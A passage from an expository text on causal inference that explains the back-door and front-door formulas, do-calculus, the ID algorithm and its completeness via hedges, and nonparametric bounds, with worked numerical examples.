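P(s, r, y | do(x)) = P(s) P(r|s) P(y|x, r)

The season is hidden, so two models may disagree about P(s) and P(r|s). One could even have four seasons and the other two. But S now appears only in the first two factors, and summing their product over s gives P(r), which is part of the observed distribution. Therefore

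P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(r) P(y | x, r), summed over r

Every term on the right side of the formula comes from the observed distribution, so two models with the same observed distribution must agree on the left side. The season affected the sprinkler only through the factor P(x|s), which the intervention removed. The formula also requires P(x, r) to be positive, since otherwise P(y|x, r) is undefined.

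To generalise this, we need to know when measuring some variables removes an association. Take any path between two variables, that is, any sequence of links, regardless of which way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collision if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set S of variables blocks the path if

- S contains a variable on the path that is not a collision, or
- the path has a collision that is not in S and has no descendant in S.

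If S blocks every path between A and B, then S d-separates them, and A and B are independent given S in every model with that graph. For this purpose, a two-headed arc counts as a hidden variable with an arrow to each end.

Collisions behave differently because learning about a common effect can make two independent causes dependent. Two coin flips are independent, but if we know that at least one landed tails, then heads on one means the other is tails.

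A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. Pearl's back-door criterion requires a set S of measured variables that contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The effect is then identifiable, and

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s), summed over s

In the pavement example, the only back-door path is X ← season → R → Y, and R blocks it.

The graph with three covariates from Pearl's 2009 survey shows why adjusting for an apparent common cause may not be enough. In this graph, Z₁ and Z₂ both influence Z₃, which affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y, so we have to adjust for Z₃. But Z₃ is also a collider on the path X ← Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂ → Y, and adjusting for it alone opens that path. Also adjusting for either Z₁ or Z₂ closes it, so an analyst who measured Z₁ and Z₃ but not Z₂ can still calculate the effect.

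The proof covers only models that have the assumed graph. In a comment printed with Pearl's 1995 article, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth pointed out that the back-door criterion requires the measured variables to block every unobserved common cause. They thought doubt about such assumptions made epidemiologists wisely cautious about treating risk factors as causes.

### When the hidden cause stays hidden: the front-door formula

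If a hidden cause affects both X and Y directly, no set of measured variables can block the back-door path through it. The effect of X on Y may still be identifiable if we can measure the variable through which X acts on Y. In Pearl's example, X is smoking, Z is tar in the lungs, Y is lung cancer and U is Fisher's hypothetical gene. The graph is X → Z → Y, so smoking affects cancer only through tar, and U directly affects X and Y but not Z.

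Every model with this graph satisfies

P(u, x, z, y) = P(u) P(x|u) P(z|x) P(y|z, u)

Striking out P(x|u) and summing over u and z gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z|x) [Σ P(u) P(y|z, u)]

where the outer sum is over z and the inner one over u. The data determine P(z|x), but the bracket contains the hidden variable. We can remove it in three steps.

1. Write P(u) as Σ P(u|x′) P(x′), summed over all values x′ of X. This is ordinary probability.
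2. Replace P(u|x′) by P(u|x′, z). The graph makes U and Z independent given X, because U is related to tar only through smoking.
3. Replace P(y|z, u) by P(y|x′, z, u). The graph makes Y independent of X given Z and U.

Summing over u then turns the bracket into Σ P(x′) P(y|x′, z), which no longer contains U, and we get the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z|x) Σ P(y|x′, z) P(x′)

Step 1 holds in every model, and the other two steps hold in every model with the graph. So two models with the graph and the same positive distribution of X, Z and Y must agree on the effect, even if their assumptions about the gene differ.

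For example, suppose half the population smokes, P(Z=1|X=1) = 0.9 and P(Z=1|X=0) = 0.1. Let the chance of Y = 1 be

| | Z=0 | Z=1 |
|---|---|---|
| X=0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X=1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

(These numbers are invented and have no medical meaning.) Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives 0.2 for Z = 0 and 0.6 for Z = 1, which are the chances of cancer if we could set the level of tar. Then

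P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24

The records show 0.66 for smokers and 0.14 for non-smokers. Here the gene accounts for 0.20 of the observed difference of 0.52, and smoking for the remaining 0.32.

We can compare two models that produce these records, with U a fair coin in both. X always equals U in the first model and equals U with probability 0.9 in the second.

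| Chance that Y=1 | X always equals U | X equals U 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Z=0, U=0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Z=0, U=1 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Z=1, U=0 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Z=1, U=1 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| After do(X=1) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The equations for Y differ, but in both models they average to 0.2 and 0.6 over the coin, so the effect is the same. This agreement alone would not prove identifiability, since another model with the same observed distribution might give a different effect, but the derivation rules that out.

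Pearl notes that most writers on experiments warn against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, and tar (Z) is such a variable. Adjusting for Z with the ordinary formula would indeed give the wrong values here, 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.56 and 0.24. The front-door formula uses Z differently, adjusting for the treatment X when it estimates the effect of Z.

Identifiability also depends heavily on which links are missing from the graph. Valtorta and Huang add air pollution that affects both tar deposits and the tendency to smoke. This puts a two-headed arc between X and its child Z, and the extended coin pair shows that the effect is no longer identifiable.

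Pearl's 1995 theorem states three conditions for the front-door formula: Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, no back-door path from X to Z is open, and X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that only the interception condition is necessary, and that the formula can remain correct when either or both of the others fail. To show that interception is necessary, they take a model in which X affects Y directly and Z is connected to neither. The formula then returns P(y), while the true effect is P(y|x).

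A single model is therefore enough to refute a formula, but not identifiability. In Wu and Robeva's example, a different formula, P(y|x), is correct whenever X and Y have no hidden common cause.

In the bow pattern, we can make the effect identifiable by measuring the hidden cause and adjusting for it, or by measuring an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect and shares no hidden cause with X or Y. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) studies which single added variable would make an effect identifiable in larger graphs. No single variable is enough if two chains of two-headed arcs, with no arc in common, link X to two different children of X, and both children and the variables along the chains lead to Y.

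### The three rules of do-calculus

Summing out hidden variables by hand soon becomes laborious. Pearl's do-calculus replaces this algebra with three rules. An expression such as P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y among cases where we observe Z = z after setting X to x. We check each rule's condition in a graph with some arrows removed. Removing the arrows into X also removes any two-headed arcs that end at X. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states the rules as follows.

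- Rule 1, for adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
- Rule 2, for exchanging an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3, for adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z.

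Rule 3 removes the arrows into Z, except those into any variable in Z that is an ancestor of a variable in W once the arrows into X are gone. An effect of Z carries information about the causes of Z, but not when someone sets Z from outside. Removing those arrows would miss this difference.

Rule 1 applies to the instrument graph, Z → X → Y with a hidden common cause of X and Y. Removing the arrows into X disconnects Z from Y, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)), which means that once we set X, the instrument gives no further information about the outcome.

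In the smoking graph, Rule 2 gives P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x) because, without the arrow out of X, the only path from smoking to tar is X ← U → Y ← Z, which the collider at Y blocks. Smokers therefore have the same distribution of tar as people we made smoke.

Rule 3 gives P(x | do(z)) = P(x) in the same graph. Without the arrow into Z, the only path between tar and smoking is again blocked by the collider at Y, so changing the tar in people's lungs would not change whether they smoke.

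The whole front-door derivation then needs no sum over hidden variables.

| Step | Justification |
|---|---|
| P(y given do(x)) = Σ P(y given do(x), z) P(z given do(x)) | Ordinary probability |
| P(z given do(x)) = P(z given x) | Rule 2 |
| P(y given do(x), z) = P(y given do(x), do(z)) | Rule 2 |
| P(y given do(x), do(z)) = P(y given do(z)) | Rule 3 |
| P(y given do(z)) = Σ P(y given do(z), x′) P(x′ given do(z)) | Ordinary probability |
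| P(y given do(z), x′) = P(y given z, x′) | Rule 2 |
| P(x′ given do(z)) = P(x′) | Rule 3 |

No rule removes do(x) from P(y | do(x), z) directly, so the derivation first adds the action do(z) and then drops do(x). Combining the steps gives the front-door formula again.

The back-door formula is easier to derive. We write P(y | do(x)) as the sum of P(y | do(x), s) P(s | do(x)) over the values s of the adjustment set S. Rule 2 lets us replace P(y | do(x), s) with P(y | x, s) because S blocks the back-door paths, and Rule 3 lets us replace P(s | do(x)) with P(s) because S contains no descendant of X.

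Each rule of do-calculus gives an equality that holds in every model with the graph, provided the rule's graph condition is met. If a chain of these equalities ends in an expression without do, the effect is the same function of P in all of these models, as identifiability requires. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) proves a converse for the individual rules, that if a rule's graph condition fails, some model with the graph violates the equality.

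Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, show that Rule 1 is redundant, because whenever its condition holds, the conditions for Rules 2 and 3 hold too. In the instrument graph, for instance, Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | do(x), do(z)), and Rule 3 then drops do(z), leaving P(y | do(x)).

The rules also reach effects that neither criterion covers. Tikka and Karvanen (2017), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, add a measured variable W to a front-door graph in such a way that neither W, nor Z, nor the two together satisfy the front-door criterion. The rules still give

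P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w) Σ P(z|x, w) Σ P(y|w, x′, z) P(x′|w)

This is the front-door formula applied separately for each value of w and then averaged.

The rules of do-calculus cannot derive the effect in the bow pattern. Rule 2 would replace P(y | do(x)) with P(y | x), but it does not apply because the path through U is open. Rule 3 would remove do(x), but it does not apply because of the arrow X → Y. Later proofs showed that an effect the rules cannot derive is never identifiable, but the pair of coin models proves that this effect is not identifiable without relying on that result.

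### An instrument without linear equations

If the equations in the instrument graph are linear, the ratio of covariances that gave the demand slope also gives the effect of X on Y. If the functions can have any shape, the effect is not identifiable. The simplest counterexample sets the strength of Z → X to zero and reuses the coin pair, but the pair below is a counterexample with a strong instrument.

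Pearl's example is a clinical trial in which treatment is assigned at random but patients don't always follow the assignment. Let Z be the assignment, X the treatment actually taken and Y recovery. In both models, 60% of patients follow their assignment, 20% always take the treatment and 20% never take it. The patient's type is hidden and affects both X and Y.

| Type of patient | Share | Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated, model C | Recovery if treated, model D |
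|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows assignment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always takes it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never takes it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Models C and D differ only in how patients who never take the treatment would respond to it. Since these patients never take it, both models have the same observed distribution of Z, X and Y. Yet P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.70 in model C and 0.62 in model D, and the average gain from treatment is 0.40 in C and 0.32 in D.

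Recovery is 62% among patients assigned to treatment and 38% among the others, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second take the treatment. The instrumental formula therefore gives 0.24/0.60 = 0.40 for both models, which is right for model C and wrong for model D. In a linear equation y = βx + u, one more unit of treatment adds β to every patient's outcome, so the effect among patients who respond to their assignment is also the effect among those who do not. The average gain is the same in every group in model C but not in model D, and the graph allows both.

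To identify a causal effect with an instrument without assuming linearity, we need an assumption about how responses vary, in addition to the graph. *The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (2026) notes that this assumption may restrict either the effect of treatment on the outcome or the effect of the instrument on treatment, and that the choice usually determines which causal effect is identifiable. *The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) lists several such assumptions for the binary case.

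If no patient does the opposite of what the assignment encourages, the data determine the average effect of treatment among those who follow it. This effect is 0.40 in both models above. To identify the average effect in the whole population, we can instead assume that no hidden trait modifies both the effect of assignment on treatment and the effect of treatment on recovery. Model D violates this assumption because the hidden type of patient modifies both effects. Treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.40 on average among patients who follow their assignment, and by 0.20 among the rest, whose treatment the assignment cannot change.

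One could also assume that the average effect among treated patients does not depend on their assignment. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) explains that this identifies the effect on the treated but still not the average effect across all patients, since the data do not show how untreated patients would have done with treatment. Both models satisfy the assumption and have an effect of 0.40 on the treated.

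Some observed distributions allow only one value of the effect even without such an assumption. But Pearl's 1995 definition requires a unique value for every positive distribution that the graph allows, and the distribution in the trial above allows at least two, 0.70 and 0.62.

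## A complete test for causal effects given a graph, 2002 to 2008

By 1995 an analyst could prove an effect identifiable by deriving a formula for it, or unidentifiable by finding two models with the same graph and observed distribution but different effects. For some graphs nobody had done either. A failed search with do-calculus didn't settle the question, because the search might have missed the right sequence of rules. Pearl conjectured that his three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect, and according to Huang and Valtorta this was still open when they took it up in 2006. They add that an algorithm in *Causality* (2000), inspired by do-calculus, misses some identifiable effects.

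### Replacing hidden variables with two-headed arcs

A graph that shows its hidden variables can contain any number of them, connected in any way. A complete test needs something simpler to work on. Kivva and colleagues credit the usual simplification, now called the latent projection, to work by Verma in 1993. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives rules that amount to the following. Keep the measured variables and the arrows between them, and then

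- draw A → B if a directed path leads from A to B through hidden variables only;
- draw A ↔ B if some hidden variable has directed paths to both A and B that pass through hidden variables only.

In the wet pavement example, the hidden season affects both rain and the sprinkler, so the projection replaces the season with a two-headed arc between them.

The projection loses some information. It replaces a single gene that affects A, B and C with three arcs, one for each pair, and it gives the same arcs for three separate genes that each affect a different pair. The single gene can make A, B and C all equal to one coin flip, which three separate genes cannot do. Yet the same effects are identifiable in both graphs, for two reasons.

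Suppose a counterexample pair exists in which each hidden cause affects only two variables. We can reproduce it with the single gene by letting the gene consist of three independent coins, where each of A, B and C depends only on the two coins that correspond to its hidden causes. Similarly, a hidden variable between two measured ones can pass on its input unchanged. So if the effect is not identifiable in the graph with separate causes, it is not identifiable in the other graph either.

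If the effect is identifiable, the algorithm described below finds a formula for it. The algorithm uses only facts that the projection preserves, namely which measured variables are ancestors of which and which of them share hidden causes, so the formula is correct for both graphs. Since the algorithm either finds a formula or proves that a pair exists, the two arguments cover every effect.

### Splitting the distribution by hidden causes

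Without hidden common causes, the observed distribution splits into one factor per variable, and intervening on a variable deletes its factor. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, extended this to graphs with hidden common causes, which are drawn as two-headed arcs. The distribution then splits into one factor per c-component, short for "confounded component". Two variables are in the same c-component if a chain of two-headed arcs connects them, and a variable with no two-headed arcs is a c-component by itself.

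No hidden variable affects two different groups, so the observed distribution is a product with one factor per group. Tian and Pearl proved that the factor for a group S equals the distribution of S after an intervention that sets all the other variables. They also proved that this factor can be computed from the observed distribution. With the variables ordered so that causes come before effects, it is the product of P(v | all earlier variables) over the members v of S.

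The smoking graph, X → Z → Y with X ↔ Y, has the groups {X, Y} and {Z}. Their factors are

P(x, y | do(z)) = P(x) P(y | x, z)

P(z | do(x, y)) = P(z | x)

To find the effect of X, we have to remove X's own mechanism from the factor of its group. That mechanism is mixed up with the hidden causes, so we can't just strike it out. But if no child of X is in the group, X appears nowhere else in the factor, and summing the factor over x removes it. In the smoking graph this gives

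P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z | x) Σ P(x′) P(y | x′, z), summed over x′

which is the front-door formula before the sum over z. Tian and Pearl proved that this condition is exact when X is a single variable. The effect of X on all the other variables together is identifiable if and only if no chain of two-headed arcs connects X to one of its children.

They apply the method to a graph with the arrows X → Z₁ → Z₂ → Y, X → Y and Z₁ → Y and the arcs X ↔ Z₂ and Z₁ ↔ Y. The back-door criterion fails because only Z₂ could block the path X ↔ Z₂ → Y, and Z₂ is a descendant of X. The front-door criterion fails because of the arrow X → Y. But the groups are {X, Z₂} and {Z₁, Y}, and neither child of X is in its group, so

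P(z₁, z₂, y | do(x)) = P(z₁ | x) P(y | x, z₁, z₂) Σ P(x′) P(z₂ | x′, z₁)

where the sum is again over x′.

The effect on Y alone is identifiable if the condition holds after we delete every variable that is not an ancestor of Y, though some effects that fail this test are also identifiable.

### The ID algorithm on a graph where it succeeds

Shpitser and Pearl published a complete algorithm, called ID, in 2006. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, their 2008 paper, presents it as a simplified version of an earlier algorithm by Tian. ID takes the effect P(y | do(x)), the graph and the observed distribution, and applies the first line of the table whose test succeeds. X and Y may each be a set of variables. "Remaining variables" are those that the intervention does not set.

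| Line | Test | What ID does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intervention sets no variable | Returns the distribution of Y |
| 2 | Some variables are not ancestors of Y | Deletes them by summing over them, and starts again |
| 3 | Some remaining variables are not ancestors of Y once we cut the arrows into X | Sets these variables too, at any values, and starts again |
| 4 | The remaining variables form several c-components | Solves each one with all other variables set, multiplies the results and sums over those not in Y |
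| 5 | The whole graph is one c-component | Stops and reports failure |
| 6 | The remaining variables are a complete c-component of the graph | Returns its factor, summed over those not in Y |
| 7 | The remaining variables are only part of a c-component | Keeps only that c-component, uses its factor as the new distribution, and starts again |

The simpler methods fail on the graph with arrows W → Z → X → Y and arcs W ↔ X and W ↔ Y. Plečko, Bradač and colleagues (2025) call it the napkin graph in *Beyond the back-door*. Adjusting for nothing leaves the path X ← Z ← W ↔ Y open. Adjusting for W, or for its descendant Z, opens the path X ↔ W ↔ Y, because W is a collision on it. Those two arcs also connect X to its child Y, so Tian and Pearl's condition fails too. ID still finds the effect of X on Y.

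1. Every variable is an ancestor of Y, so line 2 does not apply. But W and Z affect Y only through X, so once we set X we can also set W and Z without changing anything. Line 3 turns the effect into P(y | do(w, z, x)).
2. Only Y remains. It belongs to the c-component {W, X, Y}, so line 7 keeps these three variables. The new distribution is P(w) P(x | w, z) P(y | w, z, x), in which z is now a constant.
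3. Z has left the graph, so W no longer has any arrow leading to Y. Line 2 sums over w, which leaves Σ P(w) P(x, y | w, z).
4. Both arcs ended at W, so the graph is now just X → Y. Line 6 returns the conditional probability of y given x in the distribution from step 3.

The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w) P(x, y | w, z) / Σ P(w) P(x | w, z)

with both sums over w. The formula first works out what would happen if we set Z, which removes the influence of W on X. X and Y then have no common cause, so P(y | x) in that altered population is the causal effect.

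To check this with numbers, toss two hidden fair coins and let W be the number of heads. Z is 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 when W is 0, 1 or 2. The chance that X = 1 is 0.2, plus 0.2 if Z = 1, plus 0.4 if the first coin is heads. The chance that Y = 1 is 0.1, plus 0.2 if X = 1, plus 0.6 if the second coin is heads. The true value of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is thus 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. An analyst who records W, Z, X and Y but not the coins would find these probabilities:

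| W | Probability of W | X=1, when Z=0 | X=1 and Y=1, when Z=0 | X=1, when Z=1 | X=1 and Y=1, when Z=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Average over W | | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The formula gives 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 with Z = 0 and 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 with Z = 1. The conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1) is about 0.62, and adjusting for W gives 0.54. Both values of Z must give the same answer in every model with this graph, so data that gave different answers would refute the graph.

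### A graph where it fails

Now add one arrow, Z → Y, to the napkin graph, and ask again for the effect of X on Y.

1. W and Z can now affect Y without going through X, so neither line 2 nor line 3 applies.
2. Without X, the remaining variables form two c-components, {Z} and {W, Y}. Line 4 solves each one separately.
3. The part for {Z} is P(z | w), which line 2 and then line 6 return.
4. The part for {W, Y} is P(w, y | do(z, x)). These two variables belong to the larger c-component {W, X, Y}, so line 7 keeps those three and treats z as a constant.
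5. In the napkin graph, ID could sum over W at this point. It can't do so here, because W is now one of the outcomes it needs. The whole graph {W, X, Y} is a single c-component, and line 5 reports failure.

A failure might only mean that this particular recipe is too weak. To rule that out, we need a counterexample pair.

Let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins, each 0 or 1. U₁ affects W and X, and U₂ affects W and Y. The parity a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

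| Variable | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | U₁ | U₁ |
| W | U₁ ⊕ U₂ | U₂ |
| Z | W, reversed one time in ten | W, reversed one time in ten |
| Y | X ⊕ U₂ ⊕ Z, reversed one time in ten | U₂ ⊕ Z, reversed one time in ten |

In both models, X and W are independent fair coins. Without intervention, X ⊕ U₂ in model 1 equals U₁ ⊕ U₂, which is W, and U₂ in model 2 is also W. So in both models Y is W ⊕ Z, flipped with probability 1/10, and the observed distributions are the same. Every combination of values has positive probability.

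After do(X=1), X no longer equals U₁ in model 1. The coin U₁ still affects Y through W and Z, but X no longer cancels it, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.5. In model 2, Y does not depend on X, and it equals 1 when exactly one of the two reversals happens, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. These probabilities differ, so the effect is not identifiable.

### Hedges, and why failure is final

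Shpitser and Pearl showed that every failure at line 5 comes with a structure from which such a pair can be built. They call it a hedge, and they define it through C-forests. A C-forest is a set of variables, all connected by chains of two-headed arcs, in which each variable has at most one child. The variables with no child in the set are its roots. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) consists of two C-forests, one inside the other, such that

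- both have the same roots;
- the larger one contains at least one variable from X, and the smaller one contains none;
- every root is an outcome or has a directed path to an outcome that avoids X.

We may ignore some of the graph's arrows when we look for a hedge, because an arrow allows an influence but doesn't require one. In the last example, the smaller forest is {W, Y} and the larger one is {W, X, Y}. Both have the roots W and Y, and W reaches Y through Z. The smallest hedge is the bow pattern, where the two forests are {Y} and {X, Y}.

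The general construction works like the example. In the first model, each variable in the larger forest is the parity of its parents, including hidden coins that each affect two variables. Since every variable has at most one child, exactly two paths lead from each coin to the roots. Adding up the roots counts every coin twice, so the total is always even. The second model is the same, except that the variables in the smaller forest don't depend on anything outside it. Its total is also always even, and Shpitser and Pearl show that the two models produce the same observed distribution.

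Intervening on X cuts one of the two routes for at least one coin. In the first model, that coin now counts only once, so the total is odd half the time. In the second model, the roots do not depend on X, so the total stays even. Shpitser and Pearl then add rare random reversals, as in our table, so that every combination has positive probability, and they carry the difference from the roots down to Y.

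The last step is to show that line 5 always produces a hedge. When ID reaches line 5, the current graph is one c-component that includes X, and the variables other than X form a smaller c-component. Lines 2 and 3 have already removed or set every variable that could not reach Y. Deleting surplus arrows turns the two c-components into C-forests with the same roots. The resulting pair of models covers only part of the graph, but we can add the other variables as independent coins, as we did for the bow pattern. ID is therefore complete, meaning that its formula is correct whenever it succeeds and the effect is not identifiable whenever it fails.

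Shpitser and Pearl justify each line of ID by the rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability. Lines 2 and 3, for example, rest on Rule 3, because setting a variable that has no influence on Y does not change the distribution of Y. Any formula that ID finds can therefore be derived from these rules. Since ID finds a formula for every identifiable effect, the rules are complete, as Pearl had conjectured.

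Huang and Valtorta reached the same conclusion independently in 2006. They proved that an identification algorithm by Tian and Pearl is complete, gave a version for graphs with arbitrary hidden variables, and showed that its two main lemmas follow from Rules 2 and 3. Their algorithm alternates between dropping variables that are not ancestors of the target and dropping those outside the target's c-component, and it fails when neither step removes anything. Kivva and colleagues have since formally defined completeness for do-calculus and confirmed that the 2006 result satisfies the definition, although the rules are incomplete for some other kinds of data.

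Shpitser and Pearl also solved the problem for effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z). *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* explains that conditioning can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, or the reverse. Take X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z. The effect of X on Y is not identifiable, but among cases with the same Z, X makes no difference to Y, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | z). If we reverse the arrow between Z and Y, X no longer affects Y, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y), but the effect given Z is not identifiable. Their method uses Rule 2 to turn as many conditions as possible into actions, then applies ID to Y jointly with the remaining conditions.

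ID is also fast. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer prove in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026) that, for an identifiable effect in a graph with n measured variables, ID calls itself at most 3 + k(n + 1) times, where k < n is the number of branches at line 4. ID returns one correct formula, but there may be others. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives two graphs in which the front-door formula is correct but ID returns a different formula.

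### The 2023 correction

Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 paper also stated the hedge criterion, which was meant to let an analyst decide identifiability by looking for hedges instead of running ID. Their 2008 article repeats it. According to this criterion, P(y | do(x)) is unidentifiable if and only if the graph contains a hedge for some P(y′ | do(x′)), where y′ and x′ are parts of y and x. In 2023 Shpitser published a note saying that the criterion, Corollary 3 of the 2006 paper, is wrong as stated, and thanking Ema Perkovic for bringing a counterexample to his attention. ID and the proof of its completeness are unaffected.

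The napkin graph with the extra arrow Z → Y shows the problem. In Shpitser's notation, Z is A₁ and X is A₂, and he asks for the effect of setting both. The graph contains a hedge for P(y | do(a₂)), as we saw, so the criterion would call P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) unidentifiable. But it is identifiable:

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(w) P(y, a₂ | a₁, w) / Σ P(w) P(a₂ | a₁, w)

This is the napkin formula again. Setting A₁ blocks the only route from W to Y, so the joint behaviour of W and Y no longer matters. For example, the two parity models give 0.5 and 0.18 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). If we also set Z, both give 0.5, because the coin U₂ alone then decides Y, apart from the random reversal.

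The mistake was to allow x′ to be smaller than x. The effect of a larger intervention can be easier to identify than that of a smaller one, because setting another variable can remove the source of the difficulty. The corrected criterion is that ID fails if and only if there is a hedge for P(y | do(x)) itself. The two versions agree when X and Y are single variables, because there is no smaller intervention to consider.

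Shpitser gives an equivalent test that is easier to carry out by hand. We may "fix" a variable if no other variable is both its descendant and connected to it by a chain of two-headed arcs. Fixing it deletes every arrow and arc that points into it. For each c-component that line 4 would produce, we try to fix all the variables outside it, one at a time. The effect is identifiable if this works for every c-component. The order doesn't matter much, because fixing only deletes links, so a variable we can fix now can still be fixed later.

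For P(y | do(a₁, a₂)), the only component is {Y}. We can fix A₁, which has no arcs, then W, which now has no children, and then A₂, whose only arc went to W. For P(y | do(a₂)), one component is {W, Y}, so we must not fix W. After fixing A₁, we can't fix A₂, because the chain A₂ ↔ W ↔ Y still connects it to its child Y.

### How often an effect is identifiable in a random graph

Researchers can also use a complete test to measure how many identifiable effects simpler tests miss. Some statisticians and economists have argued that graphs like the smoking example, which need more than back-door adjustment, rarely occur in practice. Plečko and colleagues examined this by generating random graphs and checking the effect of one randomly chosen variable X on another, Y.

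They used six random graph models, combining three ways of drawing the arrows with two ways of adding hidden causes. They drew the arrows by including each possible arrow independently with probability p, by choosing uniformly among all graphs without cycles, or by a process in which a few variables collect many links. They added hidden causes by including each two-headed arc independently with probability q, or by hiding each variable with probability q and taking the latent projection. For each setting they drew 10,000 graphs, most with five to ten variables and some with up to 50.

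In all these models, fewer effects were identifiable in denser graphs. With two variables, the effect is unidentifiable only if both the arrow and the arc are present, so the probability of identification is 1 − pq, or 75% when p = q = 0.5.

Back-door adjustment handled more than 70% of the identifiable cases in every model and more than 85% in most. Tian and Pearl's 2002 condition, applied to the ancestors of Y, handled more than 99% in every model. The napkin graph is one of the few identifiable cases that condition does not handle.

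These shares include cases in which X has no directed path to Y, where the effect is trivially zero, and Plečko and colleagues count those as successes for back-door adjustment. Counting the cases for three variables shows how much this can matter. Suppose each possible arrow and arc is present with probability one half, Y comes last in the causal order, and X is either of the other two variables. The effect is identifiable in 85 of the 128 equally likely cases, or 66%, but in 56 of those 85, X has no directed path to Y. Among the 72 cases in which X can affect Y, the effect is identifiable in only 29, or 40%. Back-door adjustment works in 28 of those 29, and the remaining case is the front-door graph.

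Random graphs are also not a sample of the problems that researchers study, and Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how causal models are distributed in nature. Researchers usually choose X and Y because they suspect an effect, and they may be able to choose which other variables to measure. The high share for back-door adjustment refers only to identifiable effects, so it does not justify adjusting for every variable that precedes X without consulting the graph. If the effect is not identifiable, adjustment still returns a number, and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong.

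## What happens when the pair of models is not restricted at all

ID and do-calculus apply to models that share a graph. If the analyst has no graph and assumes only that some structural causal model without feedback produced the data, the model class contains every such model of the measured variables. X may cause Y in some of these models and Y may cause X in others, and any number of hidden variables may affect both.

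The two coin models that give 0.75 and 0.55 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) both belong to this class, so the effect is not identifiable in it. But the data limit how far apart the effects in two such models can be.

### Bounds from the data alone

Let X and Y be binary, and take any model in the class. In some background settings, the model's own equations already give X the value x. Replacing the equation for X by the constant x changes nothing there, so these cases contribute exactly P(x, y) to P(y | do(x)). In the other cases, which have probability 1 − P(x), the records show Y under the other value of X. They do not show what Y would have been under x, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 1 − P(x). Therefore

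P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

In the coin table, P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.4 and P(X=1) = 0.5, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

Every value in this interval occurs in some model. Let a hidden variable pick one of the four combinations of X and Y, with the probabilities in the table, and let X and Y take the values it picks. If someone sets X to a value other than the one picked, let Y be 1 with probability q. This never happens without an intervention, so q does not affect the observed distribution. But after do(X=1), the probability that Y = 1 is 0.4 + 0.5q, which runs from 0.4 to 0.9 as q goes from 0 to 1.

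Some graphs narrow the interval to one point:

| Causal graph | P(Y=1 after do(X=1)) for the coin table |
|---|---|
| X → Y, no hidden common cause | 0.8 |
| Y → X, or only a hidden common cause | 0.5 |
| X → Y and a hidden common cause | Anything from 0.4 to 0.9 |

An analyst who knows only that the bottom graph is right therefore knows no more about this effect than one who has no graph.

James Robins derived these bounds in 1989, and the economist Charles Manski derived them independently in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, which first circulated that year (Manski, 1989). Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit both and work out what the bounds imply for the average effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). The interval for this difference runs from minus the probability that X and Y differ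 to the probability that they agree, so it always contains zero and has width 1, half that of the full range from −1 to 1. For the coin table, it runs from −0.2 to 0.8. So without further assumptions, data on X and Y can never prove that a treatment helps or harms on average.

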